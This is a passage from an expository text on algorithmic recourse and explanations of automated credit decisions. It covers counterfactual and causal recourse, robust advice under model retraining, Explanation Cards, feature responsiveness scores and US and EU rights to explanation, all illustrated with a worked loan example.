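Gradient descent needs the model's derivatives, and integer programming needs its weights. An outside party such as a consumer organisation might have neither, in which case it could only submit made-up applications and record the decisions.

Several kinds of search work under this restriction. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate profiles, alters and combines the best ones, and repeats. Graph methods link similar people in a dataset and follow the shortest chain from the applicant to someone who was approved. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, which first finds any input that changes the decision and then improves that input.

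A two-step search for the loan applicant could start from the reference person, with an income of 50, a debt of 4 and three accounts, and then move each feature back towards the applicant's value as long as the lender still approves. If it adjusts accounts first, then debt, then income, it ends at four accounts, a debt of 8 and an income of 48, the plan that costs 16. If it adjusts income before debt, it stops at an income of 44, a debt of 4 and four accounts. That profile also scores 50 but costs 20, and the search cannot improve it by moving any single feature further back.

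Query methods therefore work on any model but usually cannot guarantee that they find the smallest change. For neural networks and sums of decision trees, the survey by Karimi and colleagues reports that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### Actions with downstream effects

All the searches so far change some of the numbers on an application and hold the rest fixed, but when a person changes one in real life, that often changes others.

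Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000, and this person's total is $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be savings of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

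A structural causal model expresses such knowledge as equations. Each equation states how a feature depends on its causes, plus a personal remainder u for everything else. In the example, savings = 0.3 × salary + u. Predicting the effect of a raise to $85,000 takes three steps:

1. Abduction: find the person's remainder from the known facts. Here u = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: replace the equation for the feature that the person acts on. Salary is now 85,000.
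3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Causal recourse searches for the action that takes the least effort among those predicted to result in approval. By the measure of effort that Karimi and colleagues use, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 directly to savings, even though the raise changes two features.

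The loan applicant could benefit in the same way. Suppose half of any extra income goes towards paying off debt, so that debt = 26 − 0.5 × income. If the applicant closes two accounts and raises their income to 44, their debt falls to 4 and their score is 44 − 4 + 10 = 50. The cost is 8 + 4 = 12 instead of 16, because the higher income lowers the debt without separate effort.

A plan can also fail because of its side effects. If the applicant had to borrow 3 thousand to move for a job that pays 48, their debt would be 11 and their score 47, so the application would still be refused.

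A causal model also separates features that a person can act on from those that change only as a consequence of other changes. People can't set their credit score directly, but making regular payments may improve it. A search that marked the credit score as fixed would miss this improvement.

In a test on 50 refused applicants from a German credit dataset, ordinary counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort than causal advice for one model and 65% more for another. For a 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. If the causal model is right, causal advice never requires more effort than ordinary advice, so the test measured only how much effort it saved. Karimi and colleagues had estimated the causal model's equations from the same kind of data, and a wrong equation would produce wrong advice.

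Getting the equations right is the main difficulty. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that observational data alone cannot identify the true causal model, and that a lender without complete knowledge of it can offer recourse only with some probability of success. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because such models are hard to build. They also had a different use in mind, helping people find errors in their records. Treating the features as independent is reasonable for that purpose, since correcting a mistyped income does not change anybody's debt, but it is much harder to defend for advice about what to do next.

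### Individual costs and preferences

A cost function based on percentiles assigns the same costs to everyone with the same features, even though one applicant may have savings to pay off a debt and another may not. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ask people about their circumstances before computing advice. A person can rule out features, rank the rest by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The method then converts the ranks or scores into weights in the cost function.

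In the loan example, it would be enough to know that the applicant finds it easier to pay off a thousand of debt than to earn a thousand more. The plan that clears the debt would then require the least effort, whatever the exact figures.

Ruling features out has a much larger effect than ranking them. Budde and colleagues simulated people who could change all four adjustable features in a loan dataset, or only some of them. They compared an exhaustive search that used the true causal equations with a neural network trained to give advice quickly. The exhaustive search accepted only plausible profiles, meaning those at least as likely in the data as the person's original profile.

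| Features each person could change | Exhaustive search: approved | Neural network: approved | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The network appears to help far more people, but much of its advice leads to unlikely profiles. When only one feature could be changed, most people had no realistic way to get approved.

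Rankings did not reduce the approval rate of the exhaustive search, but many people still received a plan that included the change they found hardest. The share was 61% without rankings and 44% with rankings and evenly spaced weights. A person whose hardest change is impossible would need to rule it out rather than rank it last.

These preferences were all simulated, so the percentages do not show how many real applicants would lack recourse. The simulations do reveal a weakness in fairness audits that assume everyone has the same options. In one simulation, race had no effect on anyone's finances but influenced which features people could change. The average effort required for recourse then differed by race, and such an audit would have missed the gap.

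Giving the lender information can also burden applicants, who may hold back details because of privacy concerns or the time it takes to collect documents. The method in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) chooses which feature to request next by weighing how much it would add to the available explanations against the burden of providing it. On seven datasets, the method requested substantially fewer features than existing ones, with similar accuracy. The order of the requests affects the advice, since a lender that had not yet asked about credit accounts could not suggest closing two of them.

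## What happens when people act on the advice

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant to raise their income from 36 to 48 and close two of their six credit accounts. The model gives that profile a score of 50, so the advice is correct today. But following it may take a year or more, and in that time the applicant's debt, their plans and the model could change.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions behind advice of this kind:

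1. Each recommended change in a feature corresponds to an action that a person can take.
2. The training data show how a change in one feature compares with a change in another.
3. The lender can ignore the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, moving a feature further in the recommended direction never hurts, and the only outcomes are approval and refusal.

The principal reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit depend on similar assumptions, although lenders may choose them differently. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests listing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. These factors are the applicant's greatest weaknesses and may be the hardest to change.

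### Side effects and costs

Barocas and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and length of employment. A refused applicant who learns that they need a higher income might take a better-paid job. Their length of employment then drops to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. Someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise gains on both features, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation states. The first applicant may not have known that length of employment mattered, because a counterfactual lists only the features to change. Causal recourse can account for such side effects, but only if the lender knows how the features affect each other.

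The second assumption fails because the spread of a feature in the data is a poor guide to how hard the feature is to change. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender by earning $7,500 more or by staying in their job for another year. The first lender would count the raise as 1.5 years and recommend waiting, while the second would count it as 0.75 years and recommend the raise. Neither recommendation depends on the applicant's own circumstances.

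Those circumstances may also include goals that have nothing to do with credit. A person who wants a new job for its health insurance probably won't turn it down because a lender advised them to stay in their current job. A parent with no childcare can't take on extra shifts, but might be able to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. A counterfactual that mentions only income wouldn't tell the parent whether using less credit could work.

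### The internship experiments

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested what happens when something outside the data matters. Participants recruited online acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor saw an explanation of the rejection, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and then chose up to four courses, each adding one star, from a three-semester schedule.

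The counsellors were meant to get the student accepted, and to do it in as few semesters as possible. The instructions said that the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out if they lost their homes. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful one-semester plan, 5 cents for two semesters and 1 cent for three, although success required at least two semesters.

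A simple linear classifier decided who got the internship. Neither the classifier nor the explanations accounted for the course schedule, which the researchers varied. A student who followed the explanation could reapply after two semesters if the schedule was aligned, but needed three if it was misaligned, even though another successful plan took two. Every participant saw both types of explanation and did three tasks for each combination of explanation and schedule.

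The experiments compared four types of explanation:

- One counterfactual showed the closest CV that the classifier would accept.
- Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, without saying how many stars to add.
- Feature attributions showed the importance of all four skills as bars.
- Two counterfactuals showed two acceptable CVs side by side. This experiment also had a semi-aligned schedule, in which only one of the two was achievable in two semesters.

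The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which left 100 of 118 participants in the first experiment, 100 of 125 in the second and 102 of 130 in the third.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
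| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

The researchers had expected a counterfactual to get more students accepted than reason codes, but the difference in the first experiment was not statistically significant. With misaligned schedules, the counterfactual led to much slower plans, and the successful ones took an average of 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took two or three semesters, about nine in ten of these took three, compared with about half of those made with reason codes.

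Participants' comments help explain the gap. Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely, even when this delayed the student. Those who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and many skipped the most important skill when its courses came too late. The bars in the second experiment seem to have led some people back to the most important skill. One participant took two astronomy courses because astronomy looked almost twice as important as the other skills.

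In all three experiments, about three quarters of participants preferred the other explanation to reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and found the bars easy to read. Some of the minority said that reason codes felt more like advice and left them more choice. A survey of preferences would therefore have favoured explanations that led to slower plans when schedules were misaligned.

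The third experiment is less favourable to reason codes than the first two. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by almost 16 percentage points, and the semester averages count only successful applications. When schedules were misaligned, the choice was between a better chance of success and an earlier start, and a student facing eviction might reasonably choose either.

The task also suited reason codes, because an extra star in any skill helped and the list ranked the skills by their true weights in the classifier. Reason codes would help less with a feature such as the number of credit accounts, where more is not always better. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data, a simple classifier and participants who had not been rejected themselves. They present the result as proof that counterfactuals can fail, a claim that does not depend on reason codes working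 well everywhere.

### Stopping short and going too far

The loan applicant may complete only part of the plan. With an income of 48 and six accounts, they would score only 40, and closing two accounts without a raise would not be enough either. They could also close too many accounts. With an income of 48 and five accounts closed instead of two, they would miss the 10-point bonus and again score 40.

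Even an applicant who meets the target may not get the loan they wanted, because lenders also set interest rates. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who would accept only a low rate. A counterfactual computed for a high-interest loan might include only a higher income, although she would also need to reduce her debt to qualify for the low rate. The lender chooses which rate to use for the counterfactual, and could choose the most profitable one.

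*Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) examines people who make only part of the recommended change, reapply, receive new advice and repeat until they succeed. They might be able to afford to pay off only two of four credit cards, or hope that a raise of $800 will be enough when the advice was $1,000. If the recommended change was larger than approval required, stopping early saves effort.

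If every explanation gives the lowest-cost change, partial progress never increases the total cost under Zhou's measure. Each step towards the target reduces the remaining cost of reaching it by at least as much as it reduces the cost of reaching any other target, so the original target remains the lowest-cost one.

Many search methods do not guarantee the smallest change, so their advice can switch to a different target when a person reapplies. Suppose a gradient search tells a person with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt to aim for $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. They get halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, and reapply. The search now gives them a target of $10,000 and $1,000. Getting halfway there would return them to where they started, so they could go back and forth forever.

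Random searches can cause similar problems. Zhou considers a person who starts midway between two targets and always moves half of the remaining distance to the recommended one. At each later step, the search is more likely to recommend the nearer target. The chance that the recommended target never changes is 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 58%. In the other 42% of cases, at least one step undoes earlier effort.

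In simulations on income and credit data, people who completed at least 30% of each recommendation almost always succeeded within 30 rounds. On the income data, completing 30% or 50% at a time could raise the total effort by about 80% with some methods. On the credit data, smaller steps reduced the effort with the same methods, probably because the recommendations had been larger than necessary. A lender could keep the recommendation from changing between rounds by recording the first one and repeating it when the applicant returns.

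### When the lender retrains the model

Lenders retrain credit models when the economy or borrowers' behaviour changes. A counterfactual that only just reaches the threshold can fall short after even a small change to the model. If retraining raised the deduction for each thousand of debt from 1 to 1.25, the applicant with an income of 48, a debt of 8 and four accounts would score 48 instead of 50.

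Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes. Robust recourse instead gives advice that should still work if the model changes a little. It minimises the price of a plan under the worst model within a set distance of the current one:

min over x of max over θ of [ loss(f_θ(x), approved) + λ × cost(x, x₀) ], with θ at most α away from the current model

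Here x₀ is the person's current profile, x is the recommended one and θ is the model's parameters. The loss is high when the changed model would probably refuse the new profile. A larger α protects against bigger changes to the model.

For incomes of at least 40 and four accounts, the loan score is 1 × income − 1 × debt + 10. If the two weights could change by a total of 0.1, the worst case for an applicant with a debt of 8 would be a drop in the weight on income to 0.9, which would raise the income needed from 48 to 53.3. If each weight could change by 0.1, the weight on debt could also rise to 1.1, and the applicant would need 54.2. The applicant would therefore have to earn at least 5 thousand more to guard against a change that may never happen.

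Some of the extra effort comes from poor search methods. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared ROAR, the first robust recourse method, with an algorithm designed to find the optimal plan for linear models. When the total change in the model's weights was limited, ROAR scored between 21% and 2,500% higher (worse) on two lending datasets. The score combines the loss with the applicant's effort, so these percentages do not measure effort alone. ROAR also tended to change more features, sometimes all of them.

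Reliable advice was harder to produce for neural networks. The new algorithm approximates the network with a local linear model, for example from LIME, and in the worst case no method gave advice that was certain to work. The methods also don't account for whether the changes they recommend are possible. When Kyaw and colleagues adjusted the plans for linear models on the German credit data to fit real categories and limit changes in age, the safest plans were no longer available.

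Advice can cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree and those who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many could use a tool that posts automatic updates every day. GitHub activity would then no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model might ignore it. A master's degree teaches people software engineering, so it should remain a useful signal even if more applicants earn one.

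Closing credit accounts may resemble the GitHub advice. If people with two to four accounts repay more often because they are careful with money, closing accounts will not make anyone else more careful. Once many refused applicants had followed the advice, people with two to four accounts would default more often, and retraining would reduce the bonus. If the bonus fell from 10 points to 5, the applicant would score 45 after completing the plan. A legal promise would protect the applicant, but the lender would then have to approve people it expected to default.

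König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid if knowing who followed it doesn't help the lender predict the outcome once the lender has their new features. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse often became invalid, while advice that targeted only the causes of the outcome remained valid in a wide range of settings. To give such advice, a lender has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it.

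### Irregular decision boundaries and Explanation Cards

A decision boundary separates the profiles a model approves from those it refuses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) shows how an irregular boundary can make a correct counterfactual misleading. In its example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years.

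She is likely to read three things into the advice:

- Monotonicity: a balance above $14,000 would also be enough.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice will still work when she is 34.
- Stability around the input: similar applicants would need similar changes.

None of these has to be true. Günther and colleagues plot a random forest's decision boundary where a recommended change works but a slightly larger one does not.

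Models trained on credit data can behave this way too. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained a model of boosted trees on a public credit dataset. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would approve them if they reduced this to 66% but not if they reduced it to 55%. It would approve another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a working credit model would reward a lower income. A lender might well catch such a fault before using the model, but an applicant cannot tell from a counterfactual whether the lender has done so.

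An Explanation Card adds the conditions under which the advice holds. In one sample card, the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. This advice still holds if the applicant saves more, as long as they do not open a checking account. According to the card, housing and other loans do not affect the prediction, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card also states that the same advice applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5.

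A card for the loan applicant could recommend an income of 50 and four accounts, and state that the lender will approve any income of at least 49 with a debt of at most 9 and two to four accounts. The original plan, with an income of 48, leaves no margin, because the lender would refuse an applicant who earned slightly less.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about a model if and only if it has a region of stability around either the recommended profile or the original one. The region may be too small to be useful, but the card would show when it is. The card describes only the current model, so it cannot guarantee that the advice will still work after the model is retrained.

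They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. A SHAP plot may appear to show that a patient's predicted risk rises with age even when it falls, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features. The card shows the range of actual changes in the prediction as age varies. If the range is wide, the doctor cannot use the plot to judge the effect of age.

### Features that can change the outcome

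A feature responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. Cheon and colleagues propose using this score instead of attribution scores to choose which features to list in a refusal notice. The method lists the values a person could reach by acting on a feature, along with any unavoidable side effects, and queries the model at each one. A score of 0 means no change to that feature alone would lead to approval.

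Suppose the loan applicant's income could rise to any whole number from 37 to 60.

| Feature | Shapley value | Changes that lead to approval | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | 3 of 24 (58, 59 and 60) | 0.125 |
| Debt | −6 | None | 0 |
| Accounts | −10 | None | 0 |

A notice based on Shapley values would list all three features, although only a change in income could reverse the decision by itself. The responsiveness score depends on which values are treated as possible. If incomes up to 80 were possible, 23 of 44 would lead to approval and the score would be 0.52. A high score does not mean that a change is easy, unless the lender adds information about how difficult each change would be.

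The scores also leave out combinations, such as an income of 48 with four accounts. A person whose scores are all 0 either needs to change several features together or has no recourse. In the first case, Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a warning not to treat the features as independent. In the second, they suggest that the lender withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators.

On a dataset of home equity loans, a linear model refused 56.1% of 5,842 people. Of those refused, 41.0% could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change several, and 22.2% had no recourse.

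The researchers then listed the four features with the highest attribution scores for each refused person. Only 41.0% of these people had a feature that could reverse the decision by itself, so any method would have left at least 59.0% of the lists without one. The actual share was 77.3% with SHAP and 92.7% with LIME. SHAP therefore found such a feature for just over half of the people who had one, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Removing features that nobody can change reduced the share of lists without one only to 70.3% for SHAP and 76.8% for LIME.

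A responsiveness list contains only features that can reverse the decision when changed, but it does not show how far to change them or in which direction. The applicant using 99% of their credit could learn that credit use matters, reduce it to 55% and still be refused. For such cases, Cheon and colleagues suggest adding the thresholds. This applicant would then see that they need to use less than 50.4% of their credit, or between 65.1% and 67.7%.

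## Why the result is usually a single fixed answer

A lender can tell an applicant to keep credit use below 50.4% only if somebody has already decided to compute that threshold. Another applicant might ask about a debt, a past mistake in their file or the people whose data trained the model. The lender's choices about what to compute determine which of these questions its explanation can answer.

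### The settings behind each explanation

Each technique needs five settings before it can run. The table lists them for the refused applicant.

| | Feature attribution | Sample attribution | Counterfactual explanation or recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The scoring formula | The formula, the training records and often details of the training | The formula and the approval threshold |
| Case | Income 36, debt 8, six accounts | The same | The same |
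| Output to explain | The score of 20 | The score of 20 | The refusal |
| Standard of comparison | A reference person | A model trained without a given borrower | A distance or cost function, with limits on what may change |
| Form of the result | One number per feature | One number per past borrower, usually cut to the top few | One new profile or a short list |

Changing any of these settings can change the answer. Suppose the lender applies the Shapley rule to the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. With the original reference person, income and accounts each get −½. Debt gets 0 because raising it from 4 to 8 doesn't turn an approval into a refusal in any of the six orders. An applicant who saw these numbers would have little reason to ask about debt, although it takes 16 points off their score.

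The settings don't include the user's question, so two applicants with the same figures get the same result, even if one is looking for an error in their file and the other wants to know when to reapply. The methods also don't account for what a user already knows or has learned from an earlier explanation. Recourse is a partial exception, because a person can rule out some actions and rank others by difficulty. These preferences affect which plan the search returns, but it returns a plan whatever the person wanted to know.

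*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) distinguishes an interactive explanation from an interactive display. Letting a user zoom in on a chart of Shapley values or sort its bars makes the display interactive, but it does not change what the values measure.

### Which questions each technique answers

Explanatory scope is the set of questions that an explanation contains enough information to answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, provide a way to compare the scope of different techniques. They reviewed existing explanation methods, identified which questions each could answer, and compiled a question bank with nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it did not make a different one, what would happen if something changed,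 how to get a different prediction, and how to keep the same one.

The next table applies seven of these categories to the loan example. It adds some qualifications, and it also covers sample attribution, which their mapping of methods to questions does not include.

| Question | Feature attribution | Sample attribution | Counterfactual explanation or recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | Partly, by dividing the gap from the reference person | Partly, by ranking past borrowers | Partly, by giving changes that would reverse the refusal |
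| Why was I not approved? | Only if the reference person is a suitable example of approval | No | Yes |
| What if I pay off my debt? | No | No | Only if the result includes exactly that change |
| How can I change the decision? | No | No | Yes, in one or a few ways |
| If I am approved, what can change without losing the approval? | No | No | Only along the change that the search found |
| Which data did the model learn from? | No | Only the most influential records | No |
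| Does this hold for other applicants? | No | No | No |

The first two questions look identical when the only outcomes are approval and refusal, but they differ when there are more. Weld and Bansal use the example of a model that identifies a bird in a photograph as an indigo bunting. The blue colour explains why the model did not choose a chickadee, but someone who wonders why it did not choose denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak. People often don't state the alternative they have in mind, which is called the foil. A lender that offers several interest rates has the same problem, since an applicant may be asking why they did not get the lowest one.

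Other tools can cover some of the gaps. Liao and colleagues match "what if" questions with plots that show how the output changes as one feature varies, and questions about the whole model with global rankings, decision trees or sets of rules. The later *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) recommends that product teams collect users' questions first and choose techniques to fit them. This should produce better explanations, but the team still chooses typical questions before any particular applicant has asked one.

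### The question about debt

The refused applicant has a score of 20 and a Shapley value of −6 for debt, and asks what would happen if they paid off the debt. Their score would rise to 36 − 0 × 2 + 0 = 36. The obvious reading of the Shapley value, that the debt lowered their score by 6 points, would lead them to expect only 26.

| Basis for the estimate | Expected rise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
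| Shapley value with a reference debt of 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Shapley value with a reference debt of 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Gradient of −2, multiplied by the debt of 8 | 16 | 36 |
| The model, with the debt set to 0 | 16 | 36 |

The first estimate is 10 points too low for two reasons. The reference person has a debt of 4, so the value of −6 covers only half of the applicant's debt. That value also averages over orders in which income is still 50, and at that income each thousand of debt takes away one point instead of two. Reducing the debt to 4 would add 8 points, and paying off the rest would add another 8.

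Choosing a reference person with no debt fixes the first problem but not the averaging. The gradient gives the right answer because the score changes linearly with debt as long as income stays at 36. An applicant given only the gradients could not tell that the change is linear. The gradient for accounts also does not include the 10-point bonus.

Paying off the debt would still leave the applicant 14 points short of approval. The earlier plan to earn 48 and close two accounts does not show this either, because it leaves the debt at 8.

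### Running the method again

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the lender only has to run the method again with a new reference person. If that person has an income of 36, no debt and six accounts, the gap is 16 points and the method attributes all of it to debt. On this view, explanations are static because of how lenders deliver them, not because of the mathematics.

This is largely right. A Shapley value depends on its settings, which anyone who has the model can change. Sokol and Flach similarly find that only some methods could, in principle, support meaningful interaction.

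However, somebody had to know that a question about paying off debt requires a reference person who differs from the applicant only in debt. The attribution also adds nothing to the answer, because calculating the gap for that reference person requires the score with no debt, which is 36 and already answers the question.

Rerunning requires skill, as well as access that applicants do not have. The lender holds the model, and applicants can't test it by putting invented figures on a real application. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM, whose job was to connect users' needs with what the algorithms could do. Even they described gaps in their own and their teams' skills that made it hard to match techniques to users.

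Rerunning the same method can also fail to answer a user's next question. One interviewee, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, found LIME's explanations unsatisfying. LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut, but users would want to know whether a skinny cut would sell better. They would need a forecast for the skinny cut, because running LIME again on the same garment would not tell them.

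Using several methods creates a further difficulty because, as Sokol and Flach point out, they can give contradictory evidence for the same outcome. If an applicant is told first that debt matters and then that its attribution is 0, someone has to explain that the first statement was about the score and the second was about the decision.

Some questions are outside the scope of all these methods. The IBM interviews produced 170 user questions, and 46 did not fit any of the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of these as too specific to one product. The other 24 included questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean, why it uses a certain feature and what other people have experienced with it. The lender could answer many of these from its records or by asking its developers, but not from any number of further runs. These counts came from designers at one company,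 so they do not show how often loan applicants ask such questions.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Computing time is a weak reason for giving only one answer about a small credit model. Tree SHAP is reported to take 0.08 seconds per prediction on 1,000 trees, so explaining a million decisions would take about 22 hours. A "what if" question needs only one query to the model. Sample attribution with MAGIC, however, takes more computation to explain one prediction than the lender used to train the whole model, so the lender could not offer it to every applicant who had another question.

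Staff time may be a bigger constraint than computing. Liao and colleagues' interviewees described product teams reluctant to spend time on explanations when they had a release schedule to meet. Designers of tools for doctors also worried about interrupting clinical work. Researchers also have an incentive to keep explanations static. Sokol and Flach note that interactive explanations have no well-defined evaluation protocol and that testing them takes long and expensive user studies.

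Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because every answer reveals something about the model. Suppose the applicant may ask for the score of any profile:

- With a debt of 7, the score rises from 20 to 22, so each thousand of debt costs two points.
- With an income of 37, it rises to 21, so each thousand of income adds one.
- With four accounts, it rises to 30, so there is a bonus of 10.
- With an income of 50, it rises to 42 rather than the expected 34, so the deduction for debt must be smaller at higher incomes.

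Four answers are enough to work out most of the formula, and a few more would locate the limits at 40 thousand and at two and four accounts. Reconstructing a real model would take many more queries, and a lender could slow this down by giving only decisions or limiting the number of questions. Sokol and Flach warn that a malicious user could exploit an interactive explainer to steal parts of a model, extract sensitive training data or learn how to game the model.

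Gaming and recourse can involve the same action. For example, closing credit accounts may raise a person's score without making repayment more likely. Secrecy would prevent such gaming, but it would also withhold advice from people who could improve their finances.

Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. Some of the IBM interviewees had to consider legal and marketing concerns about revealing how an algorithm worked. Others feared that explanations would expose reasoning that users would consider wrong, oversimplified or outdated. An applicant who keeps asking questions is more likely to find such reasoning than one who reads a short list of factors.

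### Notices to US borrowers

Regulation B does not require US lenders to answer further questions about the reasons they give for a refusal. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that properly uses the sample forms in the regulation meets the requirement (CustomsMobile copy, last checked for updates in August 2026).

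Lenders must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms, as the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate these explanations. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but would not rely on the documents during its review.

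The law that the circular interpreted remained in force after the withdrawal. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, to the test for unintentional discrimination, the rule against discouraging applicants and the provisions on special-purpose credit programmes. None of them affects the duty to give reasons. In late 2026, US lenders must therefore still state their principal reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to derive them from a complex model.

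If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also give the applicant the bureau's contact details, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. But as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* explains, the notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, so an applicant with questions about the decision has to ask the lender.

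### The right to an explanation in Europe

The Austrian phone customer's case shows how a company can supply information that explains very little. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had been refused because of the assessment. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

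In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must also help the person express their point of view and contest the decision. A list of reasons may not be enough for this, since an applicant may need to ask about a particular figure before they can challenge it.

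The CJEU left it to the Austrian court to decide whether showing how different data would have changed the result was enough, and did not specify how many variations a company must show. A table of scores at several levels of debt would answer the loan applicant's question about debt, but a single counterfactual would not. The GDPR's preamble provides for access to personal data "easily and at reasonable intervals", so a person can make another request later, but this does not amount to a right to have every follow-up question answered.

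The judgment also limits what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that wants to protect information must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access and decides what to disclose. The applicant may still never see the formula. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access when trade secrets were at stake is incompatible with the GDPR.

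Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make the decision, not the provider that built it. A refused borrower could therefore ask the lender for the explanation. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply then.

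Borrowers can probably make little use of Article 86 yet. It began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, did not change or postpone it. But Article 86 depends on these systems being classified as high-risk, and the amendment delayed the rules for that classification until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an existing credit model outside Article 86 for years, and the amendment does not specify whether retraining the model on new borrowers would count as a significant change.

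## What users ask next and what they wrongly infer

People who use explanations at work say they want to ask about what an explanation leaves out. Experiments show that people also infer answers from an explanation that it does not support, often with confidence.

### What experienced users want

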